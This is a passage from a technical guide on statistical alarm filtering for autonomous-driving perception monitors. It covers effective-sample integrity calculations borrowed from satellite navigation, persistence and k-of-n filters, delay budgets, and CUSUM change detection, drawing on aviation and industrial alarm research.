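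The receiver does not know its true error, so it computes a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. In satellite-based augmentation systems (SBAS), which broadcast corrections to the satellite signals, the protection level is the estimated standard deviation of the error multiplied by a factor K. Mimouni, Maliet and Antic explain in *A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs* why the standard sets K to 5.33 for vertical guidance. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with a probability of 10⁻⁷, the limit they use for the vertical direction. The standard assumes that errors stay perfectly correlated for 360 seconds, so an aircraft's whole approach to landing counts as one sample.

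That is the most optimistic assumption possible. At the other extreme, all the samples are independent. Only errors that outlast the 6-second limit matter, and any such error must be present on at least one of a series of samples spaced 6 seconds apart, so 25 samples cover the approach. If those 25 were independent, a K of 5.33 would allow a risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, 25 times the limit. Keeping to the limit takes a K of 5.88. Mimouni and colleagues compare the two approaches for three operations:

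| Operation | Samples assumed by the standard | Standard K | Samples one alert time apart | K if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision approach, vertical | 1 | 5.33 | 25 | 5.88 |
| Precision approach, horizontal | 1 | 6.0 | 25 | 6.50 |
| One hour en route | 10 | 6.18 | 360 | 6.74 |

They prove that, for normally distributed errors, K is largest when the samples are independent. Real position errors tend to have heavier tails than a normal distribution. For such errors, they divide the permitted risk by the number of samples. This gives almost the same K, provided that a normal distribution still bounds the errors at that much smaller probability.

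Assuming that samples are independent is cautious here, as it is for any system that can fail because of a single bad sample. In a confidence interval, though, the same assumption makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The 6-second spacing also works for perception monitors. A false alarm of at least 20 frames must include one of frames 20, 40, 60 and so on. If the false-alarm rate is 0.001 on every frame, the chance of such an alarm in a minute of driving is at most 30 × 0.001, or 3%, however the frames depend on one another. Adding up all 600 frames gave the earlier bound of 60%.

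### Published numbers of effective samples

Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) is a newer method in which the receiver checks satellites from several constellations against one another. Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity Over Time in Advanced RAIM*, set out a way to estimate its "number of effective samples", which links the risk over an operation to the risk on one sample. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, divide the permitted risk by this number when they calculate the protection level. They put its upper limit at 25 for an LPV approach and 360 to 450 for an hour of flight, and say that modelling the correlation can reduce the number. They allow a different number for false alerts.

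Modelled estimates of the effective number of independent samples vary widely. Bang, Milner and Macabiau (2019), in *Sample Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, cite earlier values of a few hundred for RNP 0.1, a standard for accurate route-following. Their own method for handling a satellite that the receiver has excluded gives about 0.9, close to the traditional assumption of one sample. A case study in *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, which assumes that the receiver takes an excluded satellite back immediately, gets more than 1,700. Part of the gap therefore comes from what the system does after detecting a fault, so an effective number from one design should not be applied to another.

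Modelling the correlation can give a worse result than ignoring it. In a test by Mimouni and colleagues, an existing method gave a K of 5.80 when the errors followed its assumed pattern exactly. When they replaced 5% of the variance with uncorrelated noise, its K rose to 9.86. The simple calculation that assumes independence gave 5.88 in both cases.

A single effective number also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* (2024) simulated LPV-200 approaches during which one satellite dropped out for 30 seconds. ARAIM appeared to fall short of the availability target over 13% of the globe when the risk was calculated at one moment and scaled up, and over 67% when the calculation followed the satellites through the whole approach. Without a dropout, the two methods nearly agreed. The same problem arises when a car drives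 from clear air into fog, because neither p nor the effective number from the clear stretch applies to the rest of the drive.

Blanch and colleagues also correct for faults that are already present when an operation begins. They calculate the chance that a fault affects some part of an interval as the fault rate multiplied by the sum of the interval's length and the fault's mean duration. This matters for driving data cut into short clips. If clips last 20 seconds and false alarms last 5 seconds on average, counting every alarm that appears in a clip makes the hourly rate 25% too high. Counting only alarms that begin inside the clip removes the error.

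### When the count is zero

When misses are very rare, a test may contain no missed episodes. If a monitor catches all 60 violations in a test, resampling by drive gives an interval from 0% to 0%, because no draw can contain a miss. A binomial calculation still gives an upper limit. A monitor with a miss rate of 4.9% would catch all 60 about 5% of the time, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of violations. Dividing 3 by the 1,200 frames in those violations (20 each) would give a limit of 0.25%, which is too low.

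Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 violations without a miss, or 1,500 hours of driving if a violation occurs every five hours. Oboril and colleagues derived a target of one severe perception miss in 20,000 hours, and showing that a system meets it would take about 60,000 hours without such a miss.

Aviation engineers have the same problem with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes the test planned for new receivers. Each trial simulates an hour of flight and fails if the position error exceeds the protection level undetected at any time. The hour counts once, however many positions the receiver computes. Blanch, Walter and Liu want a compliant receiver to have at most a 1% chance of failing the whole test, and a receiver with twice the permitted risk to have at most a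 1% chance of passing. This would take more than 300 million trials.

To reduce that number, they assume that nearly all the risk comes from satellite faults and simulate faults at about 830 times their real rate. The permitted failure rate rises by the same factor, so about 380,000 trials are enough, with up to 45 failures allowed. The simulated noise has a correlation time of 4 seconds, which is short enough to give the receiver many separate chances to fail in an hour but too long for the receiver to average the noise away before an alert is due.

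A tester of perception monitors can similarly stage violations, by covering a lens or placing unusual obstacles on a track, and multiply the measured miss rate by the number of violations per hour on ordinary roads. The satellite engineers start from a list of faults with published probabilities, but no comparable list exists for everything that can mislead a camera. Staged tests also can't measure the miss rate for violations nobody thought to stage.

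## Choose a filter that ignores brief alarms

A persistence filter, also called a debounce filter, raises the alarm only after the monitor's raw signal has lasted or recurred for a set number of frames. How much it helps depends mostly on how long the false alarms last. The developer should choose the filter's settings on the same drives used to choose the alarm threshold.

Refineries and power stations use the same filters, called delay timers, because their operators also receive too many alarms. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) cites a guideline of at most six alarms an hour on average, and a survey that found 36 an hour in oil and gas plants and 54 in petrochemical plants. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the ten minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven.

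### Count consecutive frames

The simplest rule raises the alarm after k flagged frames in a row:

```
count = 0
each frame:
    if the monitor flags the frame: count = count + 1
    otherwise:                      count = 0
    the alarm is on while count >= k
```

Each run of at least k flagged frames produces one alarm, and shorter runs produce none. Under the two-state chain, a run reaches k frames with probability r^(k−1), so the number of false alarms an hour is F × p × (1 − r) × r^(k−1).

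The table applies the rule to three illustrative hours without violations. In the first two, the monitor flags 1% of frames. The third is the earlier invented hour with 90 one-frame runs and ten 50-frame runs, here taken as false alarms.

| Frames required in a row | Independent frames | Chain with r = 0.9 | 90 flickers and 10 long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 356 | 36 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 | 10 |
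| 3 | 0.036 | 29 | 10 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 14 | 10 |
| 23 | practically 0 | 3.5 | 10 |

If frames are independent, requiring three consecutive alarm frames reduces false alarms from 356 an hour to about one every 28 hours. When r is 0.9, the same rule removes only seven of the 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing those 36 by a factor of ten requires 23 consecutive frames, which delays every correct alarm by at least 2.2 seconds, longer than some of the deadlines calculated earlier.

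In the last column, requiring a second frame removes all the flicker, and after that nothing changes until the rule requires more than 50 frames. A false alarm that lasts three seconds while the car approaches a steel bridge would pass any rule of up to 30 frames. A developer can find the right k where the steep part of the run-length plot ends. If the plot has no steep part, the filter will not help much, and the developer has to fix the cause of the false alarms.

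### Accept k of the last n frames

A monitor may also flicker during a real violation, and a consecutive counter then keeps starting again from zero. A more tolerant rule counts the flagged frames in a sliding window:

```
each frame:
    store 1 if the monitor flags the frame, otherwise 0
    discard the value from n frames ago
    the alarm is on while the n stored values add up to k or more
```

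Suppose the monitor has an independent 50% chance of flagging each frame of a 20-frame violation. A filter that requires three flagged frames in a row detects 79% of such violations, while one that requires three flagged frames within five consecutive frames detects 98%.

The tolerance also lets more false alarms through. If frames are independent, a new alarm starts when the current frame is flagged, the frame leaving the window was not, and exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 frames between them were. The number of false alarms an hour is therefore

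F × C(n−1, k−1) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k+1)

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 frames out of n − 1. With p at 0.01, three of five gives 0.21 false alarms an hour, about six times as many as three in a row. Under the chain with r at 0.9, both rules give 29, because nearly all the false alarms are solid runs. When false alarms last and correct alarms flicker, the sliding window costs almost nothing in extra false alarms.

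After a long run of flagged frames ends, the window keeps the alarm on for another n − k frames, two in this case.

### Average the score

Many monitors produce a score for each frame and flag the frame when the score exceeds a threshold. Averaging the scores before applying the threshold keeps information that a count of flags discards, such as whether a frame was barely over the limit or far over it. A moving average takes the mean of the last n scores. An exponentially weighted average needs only one stored number, S:

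```
each frame:
    S = w × score + (1 − w) × S
    the alarm is on while S > threshold
```

With w at 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, a score that jumps from 0 to 1 raises the alarm on the fourth frame. A single clean frame lowers S by only a fifth. If scores have no upper limit, one extreme value can raise the alarm on its own, so it makes sense to cap them.

When noise is independent between frames, a w of 0.2 reduces its standard deviation to a third, as does a plain average of nine frames. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, and the correlation shrinks by that factor with each additional frame of separation, the nine-frame average still has 87% of the original standard deviation. Averaging, like counting, is therefore less effective when noise is correlated between frames.

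Adnan calculated how moving averages affect false and missed alarms, using independent samples from two normal distributions, one for a healthy plant and one for a fault. With the threshold set to make the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates equal, both were 7.9% for an average of two samples and 0.3% for an average of eight, but the alarms came later with eight. Successive averages are correlated because they share samples, even when the samples themselves are independent. His calculation accounts for this correlation, which an earlier formula had ignored.

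### Use two thresholds, or delay the switch-off

An average can hover around its threshold. If the score alternates between 1 and 0, the weighted average above settles into a swing between 0.56 and 0.44, so the alarm switches on and off with every frame. Separate thresholds for switching on and off prevent this. Engineers call the gap between the two a deadband:

```
each frame:
    if the alarm is off and the score > upper threshold: switch it on
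    if the alarm is on and the score < lower threshold:  switch it off
```

With an upper threshold of 0.5 and a lower one of 0.3, the same swing produces a single alarm.

A deadband does little against isolated spikes. Adnan models an alarm with a deadband as a two-state chain and finds that it is on for a share a / (a + b) of the time, where a is the probability that a sample exceeds the upper threshold and b the probability that it falls below the lower one. If the score follows a standard normal distribution, independent from frame to frame, and both thresholds are 2, there are about 800 false alarms an hour and the alarm is on 2.3% of the time. Lowering the lower threshold to 0 only reduces the count to about 783, and the alarm is then on 4.4% of the time because each false alarm lasts about twice as long.

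Delayed switch-off achieves something similar when there is no score, only a flag:

```
each frame:
    if the monitor flags the frame: switch the alarm on; quiet = 0
    otherwise:                      quiet = quiet + 1
                                    if quiet >= m: switch the alarm off
```

In the car, this rule joins alarms separated by fewer than m quiet frames, as a merging rule does in the scoring, so the driver feels one braking instead of several. It has almost no effect on the number of false alarms when they are far apart. With 36 ten-frame false alarms an hour and m at 10, the hour still has about 36 alarms, but they now last 19 frames on average, and the alarm is on for 1.9% of the time instead of 1%.

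### Markov models of industrial timers

Most filters combine a delay before switching on with a delay before switching off. Adnan, working at the University of Alberta, calculates the error rates of these combinations with Markov chains. A timer that needs three samples has four states: no alarm, one sample counted, two samples counted, and alarm. Each sample over the limit moves the chain one state forward, and a sample under the limit returns it to the start. Extra states after the alarm count the samples under the limit in the same way. The long-run share of time in the alarm states is

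a^k (1 + b + … + b^(m−1)) / [a^k (1 + b + … + b^(m−1)) + b^m (1 + a + … + a^(k−1))]

where a is the probability that a sample is over the limit and b = 1 − a. During normal operation, this share is what alarm engineers call the false-alarm rate. During a fault, the share of time outside the alarm states is the missed-alarm rate. Both are shares of samples, but the same chain also gives the number of alarms, since new ones begin at a rate of F × a^k × b^m divided by the expression in square brackets.

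The next table gives the results for a monitor that flags 1% of frames without a violation and 80% of frames during one, both independently:

| Frames to switch on | Quiet frames to switch off | False alarms an hour | Violation-free time with the alarm on | Violation time with the alarm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 356 | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.0001% | 49% |
| 1 | 3 | 349 | 3% | 0.8% |
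| 3 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.0003% | 3% |

The filter in the second row removes the false alarms, but the alarm is off for half of every long violation because each missed frame switches it off and three more frames must pass before it returns. Waiting for three quiet frames before switching off fixes this with almost no drawback. These shares apply to a long violation after the timer has settled, and they give little information about how soon the first alarm comes.

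Adnan extends the chains to k-of-n timers, which need many more states because an alarm can build up in several ways. His program lists every possible recent history and merges those that behave identically. For a timer that switches on after three of four samples and off after two of three, merging reduces 16 states to nine. Unlike the sliding window above, his k-of-n timer empties its window whenever an alarm clears, so that old samples cannot immediately raise another alarm.

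He derived an explicit formula for two of n samples. With a at 0.01 and 10 frames a second, the rate calculated from his formula is 3.6 false alarms an hour for two in a row and 13.6 for two of five. He also compared the timers across all thresholds, on simulated data with equal spread and means of 0 and 2. Five in a row separated normal from faulty samples better than four in a row, which did better than four of five. Three of five raised the alarm soonest. The k-of-n timers were less sensitive to small changes in the threshold, which is useful if nobody can set it precisely.

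Using several rules at once is a much older idea. In 1956 the Western Electric Company published tests for factory measurements, which signal a problem if one sample lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, if two of three lie more than two away, if four of five lie more than one away, or if eight in a row fall on the same side. A large deviation therefore raises an alarm at once, while a small one must persist over several samples. For independent, normally distributed samples and one side of the mean, the four tests have false-alarm probabilities of about 0.14%, 0.15%, 0.28% and 0.39% per sample.

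*Design and Analysis of Improved Alarm Delay-Timers*, by Zang, Yang and Huang, applies the same idea to a consecutive counter. A value so extreme that normal operation almost never produces it raises the alarm immediately, without waiting for the count. In a simulation with 50,000 normal and 50,000 abnormal samples, the false-alarm rate was 15.9% for a plain threshold, 2.7% for a three-sample timer and 2.0% for the modified timer. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper gives the ordinary timer an average delay of 1.1 samples, and a rule that needs three samples in a row normally has to wait at least two. The shortcut is still sensible for a monitor whose score reliably separates extreme cases.

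### When samples are correlated

All of Adnan's formulas assume that samples are independent. *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes* (Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni, 2017) drops this assumption because samples from real processes are correlated, especially when a controller keeps acting on the process. A timer's false-alarm rate is then the joint probability that all the required samples exceed the limit, which can't be calculated by multiplying their separate probabilities.

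Tulsyan and colleagues estimate the joint probability by simulating many random copies of the process with a mathematical model of the plant and calculating the share that stay above the limit for the whole window. Because the process changes over time, the result does too, so they define both an average and a worst-case rate. Developers rarely have a comparable model of everything that affects a camera, but they can run the filter over recorded drives, count the alarms in each, and report the worst drive next to the average.

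Their missed-alarm rate does not apply to a consecutive timer. It is the probability that every sample in the window falls below the limit, but a consecutive timer raises no alarm if any one of them does. If a monitor flags each violation frame independently with 80% probability, it misses all three frames in a three-frame window 0.8% of the time and at least one of them 49% of the time.

### Tests on learned monitors

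Two 2026 studies examined how recent history helps monitors of neural networks. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested alarm rules on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a sentence about its next manoeuvre and also outputs a planned path. The monitor uses a language model to score how well the path matches the sentence, and flags the plan if the score is 2 or less out of 5.

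Because the model makes a new plan every tenth of a second, a bad plan may be replaced before the car has followed much of it. To find out whether lasting mismatches are a better signal, they took 92 plans that people had labelled, 25 of them mismatched, and ran the monitor on each plan and the four before it. The table gives the number of alarms (calculated from their precision and recall):

| Rule | Correct alarms (of 25) | False alarms (of 67) | Precision |
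|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan only | 22 | 16 | 0.58 |
| Two in a row | 15 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Three in a row | 11 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Two of three | 19 | 16 | 0.54 |
| Three of five | 17 | 19 | 0.47 |
| Weighted vote, halving every two steps | 19 | 15 | 0.56 |

Requiring two flags in a row removed 14 of the 16 false alarms and seven of the 22 correct ones. Requiring a third removed four more correct alarms and no more false ones. This pattern fits a monitor whose false alarms are mostly flicker. Some of the flicker may come from the language model, which chose its answers partly at random.

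The filter also did better than a stricter threshold. Flagging only plans with the lowest score gave a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.42 on the full set of 100 plans, while requiring two alarms in a row gave 0.88 and 0.60 on the 92. A developer should always make this comparison, because raising the threshold is simpler and doesn't delay alarms for strong signals.

The voting rules look worse than ignoring earlier plans, but the test put them at a disadvantage because only the last plan in each window had a label. If the three plans before it were truly mismatched and the last was fine, a vote would raise an alarm that counted as false. The sample was also small, so the 95% interval for 15 of 25 runs from 39% to 79%. The rules ran only on recordings, and this version could not have kept up with a moving car because the language model took about 30 seconds per plan.

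The second study is that of Yatbaz and colleagues, whose monitor for lidar detectors learns how to use earlier frames instead of following a fixed rule. A small neural network reads summaries of the detector's internal values from several successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed an object. In the tests described earlier they compared one frame with four. They also varied the number of frames in a larger version of the monitor, again with the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object:

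| Frames used | Time covered | False-alarm rate per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | single moment | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.798 |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.827 |
| 6 | 2.5 s | 0.781 |
| 8 | 3.5 s | 0.774 |

Eight frames did better than one, but four did no better than one, so the gain from using more frames is small and irregular. The result for four frames varied by about 0.017 between training runs, which is about a third of the gap between the first row and the last.

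They also tested plain averaging on a monitor that treats low detector confidence as a warning. Its false-alarm rate was 0.957 with one frame and 0.959 with the average of four. The confidence score ranked frames worse than chance, partly, they suggest, because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score. Averaging smooths such a score but does not make it better at separating good frames from bad ones.

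### Faults that slip through

A consecutive counter can miss a violation that the monitor flags in most frames. The table shows when each rule first raises the alarm if the monitor repeats a fixed pattern throughout a violation. The average uses the earlier w of 0.2 and threshold of 0.5, with a score of 1 for a flagged frame and 0 for a quiet one.

| Repeating pattern | Frames flagged | Three in a row | Three of the last five | Weighted average |
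|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flagged, 1 quiet | 67% | never | frame 4 | frame 5 |
| 1 flagged, 1 quiet | 50% | never | frame 5 | frame 11 |
| 2 flagged, 3 quiet | 40% | never | never | frame 12 |
| 1 flagged, 2 quiet | 33% | never | never | never |

Every rule misses some pattern, however long the violation lasts. A counter that steps down by one on a frame without an alarm, instead of resetting to zero, would catch the first pattern. The CUSUM method in the next section builds on this idea.

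In October 2008, a fault that matched the timing of a filter caused a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia to pitch nose-down twice without any command from its pilots, injuring many people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation (AO-2008-070) traced the fault to one of the aircraft's three air-data units, which was sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the flight computers detected a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live signal. This worked for single spikes, but if a second spike came about 1.2 seconds after the first, it was present when the computers returned to the live signal, and they acted on it.

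Like the A330's filter, which protected a control system from bad data, a monitor's filter against needless alarms has a fixed time window that a recurring fault can match. Ordinary test drives are unlikely to contain the one spacing that defeats the filter. A developer can search for it by feeding the filter artificial pulses of every length and spacing, up to several times its window, and listing the patterns that never raise an alarm or that raise one on every pulse. The developer then checks whether anything could produce those patterns in the sensors, such as wiper blades, flickering LED lamps or a loose connector.

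The length of a filter, like a merging gap, should be set in seconds. If false alarms last one second on average, a three-frame rule removes 19% of them at 10 frames a second but only 7% at 30.

The filter also needs a rule for frames where the monitor gives no output because the computer was busy or the camera dropped an image. It can count such a frame as quiet, count it as flagged, or leave the count unchanged. Counting it as quiet resets a counter of consecutive flagged frames, so an overloaded computer could prevent an alarm. Leaving the count unchanged is safer, provided a separate timer raises an alarm when too many frames in a row are missing.

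## Set the detection delay against the alarm rate

A filter removes false alarms but also delays correct ones, so choosing its length means weighing the false alarms that one more frame would remove against the correct alarms it would push past the deadline.

### How long k detections in a row take

Suppose the monitor flags each frame of a violation with probability d, independently of the other frames, and the filter requires k flagged frames in a row. Let E(k) be the average number of frames until the alarm. The monitor first has to flag k − 1 frames in a row, which takes E(k − 1) frames on average, and then it needs one more. With probability d it flags that frame too and the alarm comes on. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again:

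E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − d) × E(k)

Solving for E(k) gives (E(k − 1) + 1) / d. Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

E(k) = 1/d + 1/d² + … + 1/d^k = (1 − d^k) / (d^k (1 − d))

If d is 0.8 (an assumed value, like the others in this calculation), the average wait is 4.8 frames for k = 3 and 10.3 frames for k = 5. At 10 frames a second, a car driving at 20 m/s travels about 9.5 metres before the alarm when k = 3 and about 20.5 metres when k = 5. The formula counts the violation's first frame as a full frame of waiting, so the delay measured from that image is one frame shorter.

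Each additional frame required in a row adds more to the average wait than the last, because a miss resets a longer count. Going from one frame to two adds 1.6 frames, and going from four to five adds 3.1. The wait depends heavily on d. Five in a row takes 6.9 frames if d is 0.9 and 62 frames if d is 0.5, so a better monitor can shorten the delay more than a shorter filter would.

### Why the average delay misleads

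Industrial alarm engineers commonly design for the average delay. Xu, Wang and colleagues proposed the averaged alarm delay in 2012 as a third measure of an industrial alarm, alongside its false-alarm and missed-alarm rates. The average is a poor guide when there is a deadline, because it doesn't show how many alarms come too late.

The table assumes a deadline of 10 frames and a monitor that flags 80% of violation frames. The last column also assumes persistent misses (r = 0.95).

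| Frames required in a row | Average wait, independent frames | Late alarms, independent frames | Late alarms, misses persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 1.3 frames | 0.00001% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 2.8 frames | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 4.8 frames | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 7.2 frames | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10.3 frames | 34.5% | 19.2% |

If frames are independent, requiring three frames in a row takes less than half the available time on average, but 4.4% of alarms are late, compared with one in 10 million without a filter. If misses persist from frame to frame, 12.6% of alarms are late even without a filter, and requiring three frames adds only three percentage points. Most late alarms then come from long runs of misses, which changing k cannot shorten.

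Two monitors with nearly the same average detection delay can differ greatly in how often they are late. The unfiltered monitor with persistent misses takes 5.0 frames on average and the three-in-a-row filter on independent frames takes 4.8, but the unfiltered monitor is late nearly three times as often. It raises the alarm on the first frame of 80% of violations but takes very long on a few of the others.

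The last row reverses the order. When misses persist, detections do too, so once the monitor has flagged one frame, it will probably flag the next four. A developer who knows only d would therefore overestimate how much a long filter harms this monitor.

Whether the average delay is a good enough measure depends on how useful a late alarm is. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, give air pollution as an example where an alarm may still be useful after the event has ended, so minimising the average delay can make sense. But if a threat has already hit its target, a late alarm is no better than none, and they argue for maximising the probability of an alarm within the required time. The second case clearly applies to a car that has lost sight of a vehicle in its lane.

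### Work out the delay budget, then choose k

The developer subtracts the computing time from the deadline, which already allows for the time the fallback needs. The remainder is the delay budget, the time the filter may use.

The next table does this for three of the earlier braking examples, assuming 0.5 seconds for the fallback and 0.2 seconds for computing. The last three columns give the share of late alarms if the monitor flags each violation frame independently with 80% probability.

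| Speed and distance | Time until the brakes must act | Deadline | Delay budget | Late, k = 1 | Late, k = 2 | Late, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, 50 m | 2.4 s | 1.9 s | 1.7 s (17 frames) | practically 0 | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| 50 km/h, 30 m | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s (3 frames) | 0.8% | 23% | 49% |
| 70 km/h, 50 m | 0.95 s | 0.45 s | 0.25 s (2 frames) | 4% | 36% | 100% |

A three-frame filter is nearly harmless in the first case and useless in the third. A single k is therefore either too large for the urgent cases or too small to remove many false alarms from the others. The filter can instead use a larger k when the obstacle is far away or the car is slow.

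Real frames are not independent, so the developer should replace these percentages with counts. For each k, the developer replays the filter over the drives set aside for choosing thresholds and measures the false-alarm episodes per violation-free hour and the share of violations whose alarm came within their own budget. The best candidate is the smallest k that keeps false alarms at a rate drivers will accept, because a larger k only adds delay. If too many alarms are late at that k, no k meets both requirements, and the developer has to improve the monitor, find a faster fallback or make the car drive more slowly where its budget is short.

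### Add up the evidence with CUSUM

A sequential test adds up evidence as it arrives, rather than counting flagged frames, and stops when there is enough. The best-known test for detecting a change is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954.

The evidence in one frame is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the monitor's reading if there is a violation, divided by its probability if there is none. It is positive when the reading is more typical of a violation and negative when it is more typical of normal driving. CUSUM keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

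```
W = 0
each frame:
    W = max(0, W + evidence)
    raise the alarm if W >= h
```

Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process*, compare the total to the number of passengers at a bus stop, which rises and falls as people arrive and leave, and returns to zero whenever a bus takes everyone. Without the floor at zero, an hour of normal driving would build up a large negative total that a violation would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

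Suppose a monitor flags 80% of violation frames and 1% of the others. A flagged frame adds ln(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4, and a quiet frame subtracts about 1.6. With h at 9, three flagged frames raise the alarm if at most two quiet frames fall among them. If frames are independent, the rule raises about 0.2 false alarms an hour, the same as the three-of-five filter.

Unlike that filter, CUSUM uses more than the last five frames. If the monitor flags one frame in three throughout a violation, CUSUM's total reaches 9 on the thirteenth frame. None of the rules tried on that pattern in the previous section raised an alarm. CUSUM can also miss violations, because its total stops growing when the monitor flags fewer than about 27% of the frames.

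Lorden and later Moustakides showed that CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, as Baron and Malov summarise. These results concern average delay, so they do not settle which rule is best for meeting a deadline.

### What fewer false alarms cost in delay

The average time between CUSUM's false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. As Wu and Siegmund (2022) calculate in *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream*, the average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount by which the total rises per frame during the violation. Putting the two together gives

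delay in frames ≈ ln(frames between false alarms) / information per frame

where the information per frame is the average evidence in a violation frame, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds ln(100), or 4.6, to the numerator. At 0.5 nats a frame, that costs 9.2 frames, or about 0.9 seconds.

A monitor has 0.5 nats a frame if, for example, its score follows a normal distribution and a violation raises the average by one standard deviation. The table gives CUSUM's results for such a monitor with independent frames, calculated with a standard approximation by Siegmund.

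| False alarms an hour | Threshold h | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.1 | 10 frames |
| 1 | 8.6 | 18 frames |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 22 frames |
| 0.01 | 13.2 | 27 frames |

At one false alarm an hour, the best filter that requires k consecutive frames has an average detection delay of about 66 frames, even with both k and the per-frame threshold tuned. CUSUM is faster here because it uses weak evidence that the filter discards.

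The average again doesn't show how late the slowest alarms are. Wu and Siegmund's formula gives the delay a standard deviation of about 8 frames at one false alarm an hour. About half of the alarms come within 17 frames, and 95% come within about 31. At 50 km/h with the vehicle 50 metres ahead, the alarm has to come within 17 frames, so this monitor would be late roughly half the time.

### Correlated frames carry less information

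The calculation adds the evidence from successive frames as if they were independent. Suppose instead that a false alarm persists into the next frame with probability r = 0.9 and a miss with r = 0.95, while the monitor still flags 1% of normal frames and 80% of violation frames. After one flagged frame, the probability that the next is flagged is 98.75% during a violation and 90% otherwise. The second flag then adds ln(0.9875/0.9), or 0.09 nats of evidence, instead of 4.4.

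The average information falls from 3.2 nats a frame for independent frames to 0.08 with this much persistence. Reducing false alarms a hundredfold therefore adds about 56 frames of delay instead of about 1.4. That is 5.6 seconds, which is longer than most deadlines on the road allow.

A developer who ignored the persistence would get a short delay and far too many alarms. With h at 9, the rule would raise an alarm on every run of at least three false flags, or about 29 times an hour instead of 0.2. Sokolov and colleagues' methods for setting thresholds also assume that observations are independent. It is safer to choose h by replaying CUSUM over recorded violation-free drives and counting the alarms. The developer can also calculate the evidence from the persistence probabilities, as in the calculation of 0.09 nats, which makes CUSUM more efficient if the estimates of r are good.

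### Maximise the chance of an alarm in time

The theory for detecting a transient change, one that appears and then disappears, fits a deadline better than CUSUM's original theory. Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, look for the rule with the highest probability of raising an alarm within a required time when the change begins at the worst possible moment. They consider only rules that keep the probability of a false alarm in any m consecutive observations, given no earlier alarm, below a chosen limit.

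This limit is stricter than requiring a long average time between false alarms. Sokolov and colleagues show this with a rule that stays silent for a long time and then raises an alarm almost at once. Its designer can make the average as long as they like by extending the silence, but once the silence ends, a false alarm is nearly certain. A monitor that is quiet all day and raises an alarm every few minutes after dark could have a similar problem.

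Conversely, limiting the chance of a false alarm in a fixed period does guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm. If that chance is at most 0.1% in any minute of driving (600 frames), the paper's formula gives an average time of at least 16.6 hours.

The best rule depends on what the designer knows about how long the change lasts. Sokolov and colleagues derive three familiar rules by comparing the most likely change with no change. If the designer knows nothing about the duration, the rule is ordinary CUSUM. If the duration has a known upper limit, it is CUSUM restricted to a window of that length. If the designer knows the exact duration, it is a moving sum of the evidence over that many observations.

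Tartakovsky and colleagues proved that a modified CUSUM is the best possible rule when the time allowed follows a geometric distribution, meaning that each further observation has the same chance of being the last. The modified rule subtracts a small constant from the evidence in every frame. In their simulations, the ordinary CUSUM did almost as well. With an average of ten observations to detect a signal of two standard deviations, the modified rule detected it with probability 61.8% and the ordinary one with probability 61.2%.

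A delay budget is closer to a fixed number of frames. For that case, they compared the modified CUSUM with a moving sum whose window matched the signal's length. The table gives the share of signals detected in time when the signal raises the average by 1.2 standard deviations.

| Observations available | Modified CUSUM | Moving sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 14% |
| 10 | 47% | 55% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% |

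Both rules had at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 observations, or about 1.8 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. The moving sum performed better at every length, but the number of observations mattered far more than the choice of rule. Both rules miss most of these signals when they have only half a second of evidence.

The moving sum also requires no estimate of the signal's strength. In tests with random durations averaging ten observations, when the designer expected a signal of two standard deviations and the real one had one, the modified CUSUM detected 17% of signals and the moving sum 25%. When the signal had the expected strength, CUSUM detected 61% and the moving sum 52%. A monitor's developer rarely knows how much a new kind of fault will raise the score, which is a reason to prefer the moving sum when the delay budget is known.

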